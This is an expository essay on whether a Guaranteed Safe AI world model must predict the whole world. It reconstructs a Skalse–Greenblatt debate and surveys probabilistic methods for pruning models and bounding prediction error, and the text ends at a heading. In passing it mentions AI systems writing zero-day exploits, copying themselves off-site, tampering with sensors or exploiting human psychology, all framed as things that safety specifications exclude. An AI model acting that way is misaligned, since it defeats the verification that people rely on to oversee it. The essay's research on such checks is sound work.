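# Must a predictor model the whole world to predict what matters for safety?

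## What is the disagreement about?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which engineers use a mathematical description of the world to try to prove that an AI system will behave acceptably, or at least to put a numerical bound on how likely it is to do so. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that highly autonomous systems and systems in safety-critical settings need such guarantees, and that the main alternative approaches are inadequate.

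Every approach in the family has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's output may affect the world. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves or bounds how likely the AI is to meet the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. The proof holds relative to the world model, so if the model omits some way in which people can be harmed, someone may be harmed even if the proof contains no error.

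An AI might run the hot-water system of an apartment block, with the boiler's temperature setting as its output. The owners' specification requires the chance that the water scalds a resident within a year to stay below one in a million. Whether a resident is scalded is a safety variable, meaning a quantity or event that the specification mentions. The boiler setting affects the risk of scalding by changing the temperature of the water at the bathroom tap. The tap temperature is an intermediate variable, meaning something through which the AI's output influences a safety variable.

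Many other factors lie on the path from boiler to skin, such as how well the mixing valve under the basin responds to hotter water and how quickly a child in the bath pulls her hand away. Others lie off that path but still affect what happens along it, such as a phone call that draws a parent out of the bathroom. To predict scalds accurately, a model has to account for both kinds. The people in this dispute don't distinguish between them, and they disagree about how much of all this the world model has to get right.

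### What the world model has to cover

Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect of the AI's output that is relevant to the specification. They do not require it to be complete, so in the boiler example it may omit the colour of the bathroom tiles. Nor must it predict arbitrary properties of the world, such as next month's gas price. It also need not be precise, so it may give the tap temperature as a range of several degrees, or list the things a valve might do without attaching probabilities to them.

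The disagreement depends largely on how much counts as "relevant". The proposal allows the model's builders to leave out anything that has no bearing on the specification and to be vague about what does. It does not allow them to omit a relevant effect, even one that nobody thought of. The permission to leave things out therefore helps a lot if few things are relevant, but hardly at all if almost everything is.

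Joar Skalse, the paper's second author, said in an online discussion of it that world models can range from very simple to very detailed. Even the standard statistical assumption that a system's inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution could count as a simple one. More useful specifications would need a model that describes, to some extent, the physics of the AI's surroundings. The model might also have to include human behaviour, though he would prefer to avoid that. He expects the work to be challenging, but no more so than other lines of alignment research, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail what a neural network computes.

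He also holds that a guarantee can be useful even if the model is not entirely accurate. Operators can monitor the AI's surroundings while it runs and switch it into a safe mode if they see a sign that the model is wrong. This helps when the warning comes before the harm, as it might with the boiler, where a thermometer at the tap would show a bad prediction before anyone turned on the bath. It would help much less when the accident is the first sign of error.

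One reader complained that the paper offers a direction but no technical agenda, because it places various existing agendas on scales of reliability without advocating any of them in particular. The complaint is relevant here because "the world model" in this literature can refer to many possible systems, rather than to one that somebody has built and others can inspect. A claim about how much the model must predict could therefore be true of a boiler controller but false of a system that runs a company.

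### The exchange of 2024

The dispute developed in the comments on the paper's announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was sceptical of the agenda of David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. He took it to involve a world model that people build by hand and can understand. The model would use sets of probability distributions instead of a single one (hence "infra-Bayesian") and predict the world well enough to count as "as smart as our AI". He thought the agenda was very likely to be totally unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour, though he said he was no expert on it.

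To explain why the model would have to be that smart, he borrowed an example from another commenter. Suppose the AI writes software. Most of the programs it could write would be harmless, but some would exploit a zero-day, a security flaw that the makers of the attacked software do not yet know about. If the world model cannot tell the two apart and is cautious, the verifier will reject every program, including the harmless ones. Telling them apart, he wrote, "probably requires nearly as much intelligence as our AI has". He also worried, with less confidence, that the harder a model is to run, the harder it is to prove anything about what it predicts.

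Skalse answered that this misdescribed the plan. He said the model has to be good only at predicting the variables that are important for the safety specification, "within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce". This is the restriction claim, which limits both the variables the model must get right and the AI outputs for which it must get them right. He added that nobody has to build the model by hand and that it does not have to match the AI at prediction. He agreed that proof checking would be hard but denied that it was necessarily unworkable, since people already verify other software that runs in complex surroundings.

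Greenblatt replied with the mediation objection. He asked whether predicting the safety variables wouldn't involve all the difficulty of predicting the world, since these variables "can be mediated by arbitrary intermediate variables". He compared predicting only these variables to building a next-token predictor (a model trained to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it) that only has to be good at lower-case scientific papers. He considered such a predictor just as hard to build as one for text in general.

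Skalse replied that this "very much depends on what the safety specifications are" and on how people want to use the AI. He pointed to proofs that engineers and computer scientists already produce about cryptographic protocols, computer programs and bridges. He listed specifications for an AI that might need only a fairly sparse model: it never copies itself to an external computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel, and never tampers with a certain sensor. More ambitious specifications might need a more detailed model. He saw no good reason to believe that a model would "categorically" have to be complete before anyone could prove interesting safety properties with it.

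Greenblatt agreed that checking outputs in specific ways can improve safety where people know how to do it, but said that conventional tools such as software analysis already do that. He thought the relevant question was whether there are interesting cases where conventional tools fail and a purpose-built world model succeeds. As a test, he imagined a world model that was as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and somehow fully interpretable. He thought it would be useless. He concluded that a useful world model would have to be smarter than GPT-3 or have a very different set of abilities, and he could not think of a plausible way for a model to greatly extend what people can check without being smart.

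Skalse replied that safety proofs mostly need a different profile of abilities from GPT-3's, narrow but deep rather than "wide but shallow". As an example, he suggested that AI tools might plausibly help to create, before too long, a detailed model of the human body for checking the work of drug-development AIs. He granted that for some complex safety properties the model will probably have to be very smart. For other properties, he pointed to existing cases which prove that a great deal of complexity can be factored out of small problems, and asked why the same could not be done for medium or large ones. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that it is impossible, but the small cases are weak evidence that it is possible, because people may have picked those problems, or designed the objects in them, so that the complexity would factor out.

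The same conversation also covered whether people can read and trust a model's predictions, which is a separate question from how much the model must predict. Even a model that has very little to predict could be opaque. Greenblatt maintained that nearly all the interesting work lies in finding out whether a given predictive model implies that harm will follow. This is a form of what researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has in some sense worked out but does not output. Skalse proposed training a model directly on the variables that a definition of harm refers to, and relying on it only in situations within the range of its training data. The reply was that developers with access to those variables could just as well show them to the people who rate the AI's behaviour and train the AI on the ratings.

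### The mediation objection as an argument

Greenblatt made the objection in a question and a parenthesis, so any longer version is a reconstruction. This one seems fair to him:

1. A model satisfies the restriction claim only if it predicts the safety variables accurately for every output the AI may produce.
2. Any variable in the world can be among those through which, or depending on which, an output affects a safety variable.
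3. To predict a safety variable accurately, a model has to predict the variables on which it depends.
4. So a model that satisfies the restriction claim has to predict every variable in the world.
5. So satisfying the restriction claim is as hard as predicting the world.

Premise 1 only restates the restriction claim. Premise 2 is more plausible than it sounds. The phone rang in the next room because a friend was stuck at a station after a storm brought a tree down on the line, so the causes of the scald already include the weather and the railway. With enough patience, one can tell a similar story for nearly anything.

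The problem starts with the word "can". Let D(V, c) mean that in circumstances c, which include the AI's output, a change in variable V would change the safety variable. Premise 2 then means that for every V there is some c such that D(V, c). Reaching line 4 in a single step requires the much stronger claim that there is one set of circumstances c in which D(V, c) holds for every V. Premise 2 does not imply this. For example, any resident of a town may be the one who phones the fire brigade, but it does not follow that they all phone on the same night.

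There is a reply to this on the critic's behalf. A guarantee has to hold in all the circumstances that the AI may meet or bring about. If the phone matters in one of them and the valve in another, the model needs both, and it needs whatever matters in any of the others. What the model must handle is the whole collection of variables that matter somewhere in the range:

R = { V : D(V, c) for at least one c in the range }

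With this repair, the argument no longer needs all variables to matter together, but it does need R to contain everything, or nearly everything. Whether R contains that much depends on the particular AI and how it is used. A device that can only set a boiler to one of fifty temperatures has a narrow range of outputs, though the range of what can happen in the residents' lives is not narrow. The range for a system that can send email, hire people and write software is enormous. Skalse's reply "that very much depends" therefore has substance, because the objection's second premise does depend on the specification and the use.

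Premise 3 is also somewhat loose, because dependence, as D defines it, is all or nothing, whereas accuracy comes in degrees. Suppose that taking account of the phone would change the estimated yearly chance of a scald by one in a billion. That would not change whether a specification that tolerates one in a million is met, except in a very close case. It is harder to say whether the builders may ignore many such influences together, because a thousand of them, each of that size and all in the same direction, add up to the entire tolerance.

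The step from line 4 to line 5 goes from the claim that a prediction has to involve everything to the claim that it is as hard as predicting everything. The usual way to show that one problem is at least as hard as another is to show that anyone who could solve the first could use the solution, with little extra work, to solve the second. Trivially, anyone who could predict the whole world could predict scalds. The objection is about whether anyone who could predict scalds could use that ability to predict the world.

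For the boiler, the answer is plainly no. A perfect table of scald probabilities for fifty temperature settings is just fifty numbers, and nobody could work out next week's share prices from them. The table is far less than a prediction of the world, however much work went into making it.

If an AI has wider powers, a predictor may have to model the whole world. Suppose the AI can install any program on the boiler's controller, which has an internet connection. One possible program looks up a certain share price next Friday, makes the water scalding hot if the price has fallen, and keeps it lukewarm otherwise. To predict accurately whether this program leads to scalds, a model has to predict the share price. Other programs could make the water temperature depend on an election result or the rainfall in Peru. A model that predicted scalds accurately for every program of this kind could be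 used to predict the answer to any question that a program can look up. Limiting the specification to one yes-or-no variable therefore does not reduce how much the model has to predict.

So restricting the variables alone can fail completely when the AI's outputs are rich enough. This is an important result, but it is all the mediation objection can establish by logic. The objection leaves open what happens when the range of outputs is narrow, and whether the verifier needs an accurate prediction at all. The verifier could forecast nothing and simply refuse every program that ties the water temperature to outside news. The zero-day example is Greenblatt's reason for doubting that such refusals would help much.

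### Three meanings of "as hard"

The word "hard" has several meanings in this exchange, and an argument about one may not apply to another. Prediction can be hard because the model must contain many variables, because building or training it requires learning a lot about how those variables behave, or because each answer takes a lot of computation once the model is complete.

The number of variables in a model, the difficulty of learning it and the computation needed to run it can vary separately. The result of an election depends on each of several million ballots, so a model of it contains several million variables. Yet the rule is addition, which takes almost no learning, and a computer does the sum in an instant. Whether a safe with a six-digit code opens depends only on the number someone enters, and the lock makes a single comparison. But a person who does not know the code has a million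 possibilities to try, and will need about half a million attempts on average.

Skalse himself gave an example of a problem that is small and easy to learn but takes a lot of computation to answer, though he used it to make another point. In the example, developers want a guarantee that a chess-playing AI cannot lose within n moves. A position consists of sixty-four squares and a few facts such as whose turn it is, and the rules are simple enough that a network could probably learn to model them very accurately. Statisticians could bound how often the network goes wrong, and the developers could then verify the AI against the learned rules. The AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, is fixed, so only the opponent's choices multiply. Even so, at thirty legal moves per position, a typical figure, ten moves by the opponent give 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. A clever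 verifier will not check them one at a time, but the methods it needs to avoid that are additional to a model of the rules.

His own point was that a model of the rules is much easier to learn than a good way of playing, and that a proof relative to that model covers strategies for beating the AI that human testers never thought to try. He acknowledged that people can write down the rules of chess by hand, that the learned model would probably contain some errors, and that the AI might exploit them. Chess also favors the restriction claim because nothing off the board affects who wins, though he did not dwell on this.

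The arguments on each side concern three separate requirements: the number of variables, learning, and computation. The remark about arbitrary intermediate variables is, on its face, about the number of variables. The comparison with text prediction is about learning, because a predictor for a narrow slice of text may have to learn nearly everything that a general one does. The worry about proof checking is about computation. The other side's denial that a world model must be complete is also about the number of variables, and its chess example is about learning. Skalse offered less on computation than on the other two, noting that people already verify other complex software and that AI might make the work substantially easier.

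Neither side can assume, without further argument, that a result about one of the things a predictor must do (model, compute or learn) applies to the others. Even if a model of a bridge can leave out the climate, the stresses in the bridge may still take a long time to calculate. Similarly, predicting scalds may require learning less than predicting trains, even if a scald can depend on the railway.

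The standard for the world model also changed during the exchange. Greenblatt first said the model had to be as smart as the AI. In the mediation objection, he wrote about the difficulty of predicting the world. Skalse ended by denying that the model must be complete. But no AI is a complete model of the world, so a world model could be far from complete and still have to predict as well as the AI. The comparison with the AI matters most to anyone who wants to build a world model. If the model has to match the AI, they must build a second system with comparable predictive power, and be able to trust its predictions, before they can trust the first.

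### Which claims are compatible

Much of what the two said can be true together. The restriction claim is about what a model must predict accurately, and the mediation objection is about what it takes to make those predictions accurate. The boiler's world model could have to be right only about scalds and still need knowledge of valves, children and telephones to be right about them. But the restriction claim does not imply the conclusion Skalse wanted to draw from it, that the model need not be as good at prediction as the AI. That conclusion may be true for many tasks, but it needs more support than the fact that there are few safety variables.

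They also agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both accepted that people can check some properties of an AI's output without a model of the whole world, and that some specifications would call for a very capable model. One can also deny that every interesting proof needs a complete model and still think that most of the proofs worth having need a model about as capable as the AI.

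Skalse and Greenblatt disagree about what lies between the easy and the ambitious specifications. Skalse expects to find many tasks there that conventional tools cannot check but a narrow, deep world model could. Greenblatt could not imagine a plausible one that wouldn't also require the model to be smart. Neither measured how large this middle range is, and a list of examples does not settle it.

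The same gap came up later in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. This post defends the programme with two longer critiques in mind: *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson. One reader responded to a passage about AI systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. The reader asked how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that allows everything real people might do and perhaps more, and how to write a specification that rules out such exploitation. The reader strongly expected the programme to fail here, unless it meant not building such systems or using them only for tasks that people can formally verify. In the latter case, the reader wanted an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work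 that those tasks make up.

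## When can the variables in between be left out of the model?

There are exact rules for when a modeller can drop a variable without changing a prediction, and they are easiest to state for a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which every variable is a node, and arrows run to each node from its parents, the variables that affect it directly. Each node also has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of its parents' values. The arrows never form a loop, and multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

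P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A network for the boiler might contain these arrows:

- boiler setting → tap temperature → scald
- mixing valve → tap temperature
- storm → train delay → phone call → child alone → scald
- boiler setting → gas bill
- scald → hospital visit

Pruning this network takes two steps. In the first, the modeller keeps the variable to predict, the variables with known values, and all the ancestors of both (their parents, their parents' parents and so on), and removes everything else. Here that removes the gas bill and the hospital visit but keeps the storm. The forecast of scalds stays exactly the same, because the probabilities of a visit and of no visit add up to one whatever happens in the bathroom, and so drop out of the sum.

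The second step removes any ancestors that the known values make irrelevant. If a sensor shows that an adult is in the bathroom, learning about the phone call or the storm adds nothing to the forecast. The general criterion for irrelevance is d-separation. Information can pass along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, until someone observes the variable in the middle. But two causes of a common effect are unrelated until someone observes the effect or one of its consequences. For example, if the tap runs hot although the boiler is set low, the valve is probably faulty. So a new observation can also require adding variables to the model. A model that uses a neighbour's complaint about cold water has to include whatever makes that neighbour complain.

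*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) turns the criterion into a simple procedure. An imaginary ball starts at the variable to predict and can travel along the arrows in either direction. If it reaches an unobserved variable from one of that variable's effects, it goes on to all the variable's parents and effects. If it arrives from a parent instead, it goes on only to the effects. An observed variable stops a ball that comes from an effect and sends one that comes from a parent back to all the parents. The model needs no information about variables the ball never visits.

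In the boiler network, the ball runs from the scald back through the child and the phone call to the storm. It also reaches the tap and the valve, but stops at the boiler setting, which the AI has chosen. When the sensor reading is known, the ball stops at the child, before reaching the phone call. The procedure takes time at most proportional to the size of the network, so anyone who already has the diagram can find out what a model can omit with little computation.

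A verifier can make only limited use of the second step, because it has to finish before the output takes effect. Observing the present lets the model leave out the past, but the intermediate variables in the mediation objection are mostly in the future. For example, nobody can observe in October whether a child will be alone in the bath next March.

There is another way to get rid of them, which is to add up over their possible values. Write t for the tap temperature and a for whether the child is alone:

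P(scald | setting) = Σₜ Σₐ P(scald | t, a) × P(t | setting) × P(a)

P(a), the frequency with which children of this age are alone in the bath, already accounts for the storm, the train and the telephone. Someone could estimate it from a survey without knowing anything about railways. The modeller can also sum over t and a, which leaves the table of fifty scald probabilities and no intermediate variables. For a single decision, a model can therefore always leave these variables out, provided that someone can find the right numbers. How much they must learn to find those numbers is a separate question. The number of variables becomes a problem again when the AI acts repeatedly and reacts to what it sees, because the table then needs an entry for every possible sequence of events.

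If a modeller has data but no diagram, it is risky to drop every variable that shows no correlation with harm, because variables that are uninformative alone can be predictive together. Shachter gives the example of a contest in which two fair coins are tossed and the player wins if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the player's chance of winning at one half, but seeing both reveals the result. A modeller who tested the coins one at a time would find both irrelevant and drop them.

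### How influence spreads and fades

A model of a system that changes over time can give each variable a separate node for every moment, with arrows from each moment to the next. Suppose the system has 100 variables, each with three parents one step earlier. A safety variable then has three ancestors one step back, up to 9 two steps back, 27 three steps back and 81 four steps back. Tripling again would exceed 100, so all the variables may matter by the fifth step. The number grows somewhat more slowly when ancestors share parents. If parents are picked at random, about half the variables are ancestors four steps back, and nearly four-fifths are five steps back.

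Even a sparse network, with only three arrows into each node, connects nearly everything to the scald within a few steps. This seems to favour the mediation objection, but an ancestor is only a variable that might matter, and counting ancestors doesn't measure how much each one matters.

A parent's influence is the largest change that it can make, on its own, in the probability of any event concerning the variable it affects. Two copies of the system could start with every variable different, with their later random outcomes matched so that the copies agree as often as possible. If the influences of each variable's three parents add up to at most 0.5, then after one step any given variable differs between the copies with probability at most 0.5. This bound halves with each further step, because a parent can pass on a difference only if it differs itself. After ten steps the bound is 0.5¹⁰,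 or 1/1024, so whatever the state of the system was ten steps ago, it changes the probability of a scald by less than 0.001.

One formula combines both effects. There are 3ᵏ paths leading back k steps. If every arrow has influence c, each path has influence at most cᵏ, so their total influence is at most (3c)ᵏ. This bound shrinks as k grows only if c is below one third.

How much this helps depends on how much error is acceptable. If an error of 0.001 is acceptable, the model can ignore everything from the tenth step back, and the first nine steps hold at most 29,523 ancestors, however large the world is. The boiler's owners tolerate a risk of only one in a million. To keep the neglected influence below that, the model has to include nineteen steps, with up to 1.7 billion ancestors. If the combined influence per step is 0.1 instead of 0.5, five steps are enough for the same limit, with at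 most 363 ancestors. In the system of 100 variables, the decay limits how far back the model must look but doesn't remove any variables, because all of them can appear at the fifth step, where their combined influence may still be as high as 0.03.

Not every influence fades, either. A valve that has seized up stays that way, so its state at one moment determines its state at the next, with an influence of 1. The bound is then uninformative, as it should be, because a valve that seized ten years ago can still scald someone today.

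Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied both the spread and the decay while working on programs that track a changing system from imperfect readings. Such a program keeps a belief state, a probability for every state the system might be in. In their small example, the variables start out independent and have only a few arrows between them, but by the third time step no two are independent, whatever one knows about the others. If the program also receives a reading at each step, this happens by the second step. They argue that it happens early in any process that does not split into completely separate parts. The exact belief state for 100 yes-or-no variables is then a list of 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities, which is more than 10³⁰.

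Their remedy is to divide the variables into clusters and, after each step, to keep only a separate belief about each cluster, as if the clusters were independent. This adds a new error at every step, while chance wears down the old ones. To measure how fast, take any two states and compare the forecasts for the next step that follow from them. Let γ be the smallest share of probability on which two such forecasts agree. Boyen and Koller proved that each step multiplies the old error by at most 1 − γ. (They measure error by relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another.) If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected total never exceeds

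ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, for example, the expected error stays below 0.01 however long the program runs.

Connections between the parts weaken the guarantee. If each part depends on at most r others and influences at most q others, the guaranteed rate drops from γ to (γ/r)^q. The rate falls moderately as the number of causes grows, but exponentially as the number of effects grows, because a fact that leaves traces in many places is unlikely to vanish from all of them.

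On a ten-variable network for freeway traffic, split into two groups of five, the method ran about 15 times as fast as the exact calculation, with an average error of 0.0007. On a network for a water purification plant, it ran 31 times as fast, with an average error of 0.006 over 3,000 steps. The error depended heavily on how the variables were grouped. When Boyen and Koller divided the traffic variables without regard to the network's structure, the average error rose to 0.13, compared with 0.0006 for the two natural groups in the same test.

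The proven guarantee was far weaker than the performance in tests. For the two natural groups, the formula gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the proven limit on the total error is 25 million times the error of a single step. Good test results are enough for forecasting traffic, but a verifier can rely only on a proof. The limit also holds only on average over the possible readings. Boyen and Koller point out that the error may be quite large after a very unlikely series of readings, and safety specifications are often about very unlikely series of events.

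The analysis extends to systems that someone acts on, as long as the outcome of each action is random enough. However, it omits correlations, and all ten traffic variables stay in the model.

### Merging states

A modeller can also shrink a model by treating several states of the system as one. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Suppose the modeller sorts the chain's states into blocks, and all the states in any one block have the same total probability of moving to each of the other blocks. The blocks then form a Markov chain of their own, and the modeller can ignore the individual states inside them. Probabilists call this property lumpability.

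Suppose a system has three states, A, B and harmed, and never leaves the harmed state. If A and B each lead to harm with probability 0.01 per step, the modeller can merge them into a single state, "unharmed". The risk of harm over 100 steps is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, however the system moves between A and B. If the risk per step is instead 0.001 in A and 0.05 in B, the modeller cannot merge them, because the risk at the next step depends on which state the system is in.

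Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same test to systems in which someone chooses actions. Two states may share a block only if, for each action, they have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks. They call this stochastic bisimulation homogeneity, after bisimulation in computer science, where two states are equivalent if every move from either one can be matched by a move from the other. Their algorithm takes any initial division of the states and finds the coarsest subdivision of it that passes the test. Dean and Givan designed it to work on compact descriptions of a system, so nobody has to list every state.

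This gives the restriction claim an exact form. The algorithm can start with the safety specification's division of states into harmed and unharmed, then split them further only where it needs to in order to predict harm. The resulting model may have two states or nearly as many as the original. The result also depends on what the AI can do, because the test has to hold for each action. Suppose that A and B are equally risky at normal boiler settings, and engineers then give the AI a new action, a short burst of very hot water. If the risk from the burst is 0.02 in A and 0.3 in B, the model has to keep the two states separate from then on, even if the AI never uses the burst.

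Exact merging is also fragile, because it rules out merging two states whose risks are 0.0100 and 0.0101. A modeller can merge such states anyway and bound the error. But according to *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003), although exact equivalence between two models can be checked efficiently, finding the smallest model approximately equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

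### Leaving variables out can create memory

Suppose A is a flat with a sound mixing valve and B is a flat with a valve that sticks. Half the flats are of each kind, and the valves never change. The weekly risks of a scald are 0.001 and 0.05, as before. A model that leaves out the valve and records only whether anyone has been scalded should put the risk in the first week at 0.0255. After fifty weeks without a scald, the valve is probably sound, and the risk for the next week is about 0.0047. After a hundred such weeks, it is about 0.0013.

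So the smaller model has to include a count of the weeks that have gone by. The full process didn't need this count because the present state of the valve was enough. Each number of harmless weeks gives a different forecast, and that number has no limit, so leaving out one yes-or-no variable here produces a model with infinitely many states.

In other cases the extra memory is small but can depend on events arbitrarily far back. Imagine a lamp with a hidden switch that has two positions. In the first position, the lamp is equally likely to stay dark or flash each second. If it stays dark, the switch does not move, and if it flashes, the switch moves to the second position. There the lamp always flashes, and the switch moves back. The flashes between two dark seconds therefore always come in even numbers. To know whether the lamp must flash in the next second, a watcher only has to remember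 whether the number of flashes since the last dark second is odd or even. But the last dark second may be arbitrarily long ago, so no fixed number of past seconds is always enough to work this out.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out the smallest memory that accurate prediction requires. Two pasts belong to the same class if and only if they lead to the same probabilities for the future, a rule that *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls the causal equivalence principle. These classes are the causal states of the process. Once the watcher has seen a dark second, the lamp has two causal states, which correspond to the positions of the switch. Until then, the watcher passes through temporary states, which the 2026 paper describes as the effort of synchronising with the process.

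Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts as well as possible. *What Is a Macrostate?* states this result in terms of partitions. Any other way of sorting pasts that loses no predictive information only divides the causal states further, except in cases of probability zero. The amount of information in the causal states is the statistical complexity of the process, which Shalizi's overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* treats as an objective property of the system.

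Under the same rule, a model of a safety variable has to distinguish two histories only if the probability of harm differs between them for some course of action that the AI may still take. But working out the causal states exactly requires already knowing the probabilities of the process, so the rule is more useful for judging a claim about a model than for building the model.

Causal states are the smallest memory only for a predictor that works out its state from what it has observed. A description of how the data arise can be smaller. In the flats example, two kinds of valve and one state of harm generate a record with infinitely many causal states, so a model that includes the valve is simpler than one that leaves it out. This matters for the restriction claim because Skalse asked for accuracy on the safety variables, and the simplest way to get it may be to put some of the intermediate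 variables back in. The mediation objection is correct that intermediate variables can be hard to avoid, but here the reason is that including them makes the model simpler.

### Wentworth's argument from distance

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that most of the world can affect a distant part of it only through a small amount of information. He compares the world to the game of Telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. Many layers of air separate a toaster from a thermometer across the room. No layer can contain more information about the toaster than the layer before it, and the amount cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. From then on, each layer passes on all the information it receives about the toaster, which is possible only if that information is carried by features that match exactly from one layer to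 the next.

In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, while the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Only these three quantities help to predict the gas's distant future. If most of the world is like this, the mediation objection is much weaker. A model of the bathroom would need the temperature of the air outside but could ignore the trillions of molecules in that air, even though each is an intermediate variable.

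The latest formal version comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what people observe. For two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Temperature is their standard example. If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from either one. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk contain no information about the details of the other.

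Their main theorem is that if one latent makes the parts independent, and each part alone determines another latent, then the first latent determines the second. This is because anything that can be determined from either part alone is information they share, and they share information only through the first latent. A natural latent therefore contains no more information than any other variable that makes the parts independent. For a world model, X₁ could be the distant world and X₂ the building with the boiler. If a natural latent Λ exists between them, a model of the building can replace the rest of the world with Λ without losing any information about the building.

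The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, flip it 1,000 times, note which side came up more often, and then flip it another 1,000 times. The second batch predicts the majority in the first almost perfectly. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority up to about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of separate parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large chunks.

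One example connects this with the decay of influence. In some Markov chains, after enough steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same, while the rest has mixed so thoroughly that it no longer depends on where it began. The component that stayed the same is then approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. In a building, the air currents would mix and a seized valve would stay seized, so a model that predicts far ahead can leave out the currents but must include the valve.

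The paper's own subject is when two agents with different internal concepts can translate between them, so it assumes that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the world into these parts in the same way. For a world model, the more important limitation is that a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂ and the two parts are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell say that this condition does not always hold, even approximately.

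A natural latent can also be large. If X₁ is a hard disk and X₂ is a perfect copy of it, then the natural latent between them is the full contents of the disk, and no smaller go-between would work. Wentworth had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that few features usually survive over long distances, but he later granted that this is arguably false in general.

Critics have also objected that the original Telephone argument covers only the limit of infinitely many layers, so it doesn't show how many a real room needs, and that its result depends on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth agreed about the limit and has since worked on finite versions. He thinks the local structure of physics settles most of the choice of variables. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against his broader hypothesis that many different minds will converge on the same summaries. By its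 own account, the post covers much the same ground as an earlier argument that the summaries depend on the observer. A verifier doesn't need the convergence hypothesis to be true, because its summary has to work but other minds don't have to share it.

Sensitivity to small errors would be a more serious problem for a verifier, because every world model is slightly wrong. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a case where a tiny change in the probabilities greatly changes the natural latent. It also proves a bound on the error from one way of constructing the latent, but the bound grows with the number of variables, so it is weak for large systems.

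A proof about how widely the theory applies also had a fatal flaw, according to an update to the forum post that announced *Natural Latents*. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser definition, which only required each part to contain all the information about Λ that the two parts contain together. The proof was meant to show that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, so the stricter definition would lose no generality. The theorems about the stricter kind don't depend on this proof, but the flaw left open how widely they apply. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the original argument, now reports a new proof from August 2026.

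Even if the new proof is sound, the argument from distance works best where nobody is trying to preserve information. People have built many systems to preserve it, such as telephone lines, which carry a sentence across a continent almost intact, and computer networks, which deliver a file without a single wrong bit. In the boiler example, news of a storm hundreds of kilometres away reaches the bathroom by telephone, although no trace of its wind does.

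## Can one yes-or-no variable be as hard to compute as everything behind it?

Suppose the builders of a world model have pruned every variable they can, and all the remaining probability tables are correct. The verifier needs a single number from the model, the probability of harm. Computing it can take a very long time even if the model is small, as in Skalse's chess example.

### A formula inside a network

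Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the problem is hard because a network can contain a logical formula. A method that computes exact probabilities for every network can therefore also determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true.

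The formula (a or b) and (not-a or c), for example, becomes a network of six nodes. Three of them, a, b and c, are each true with probability 0.5. Two more represent the brackets. One is true exactly when a or b is true, and the other exactly when a is false or c is true. The last node, F, is true exactly when both brackets are true.

If a is true, the first bracket holds and the second requires c to be true. Since b can be either, this gives two solutions. If a is false, the second bracket holds and the first requires b to be true. Here c can be either, which gives two more. So 4 of the 8 equally likely assignments make F true, and its probability is 0.5. In general, for a formula with n variables:

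P(F) = (number of solutions) / 2ⁿ

Anyone who can compute P(F) exactly can therefore count the solutions by multiplying by 2ⁿ, and can tell whether a solution exists by checking whether P(F) is zero. A fast way to tell, for every formula, whether a solution exists would yield a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. If a formula contains no "not", making every variable true solves it, but nobody knows a fast way to count the solutions of all such formulas.

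F could be a safety variable, with harm occurring exactly when the formula is true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets of three variables each needs a network of 899 nodes if a chain of two-parent "and" nodes joins the brackets. The tables have fewer than 5,000 rows in total, and anyone who understands "and", "or" and "not" can fill them in. But the variables have more than 10³⁰ possible assignments to count over. Pruning doesn't help, because every other node is an ancestor of F.

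### What sampling changes

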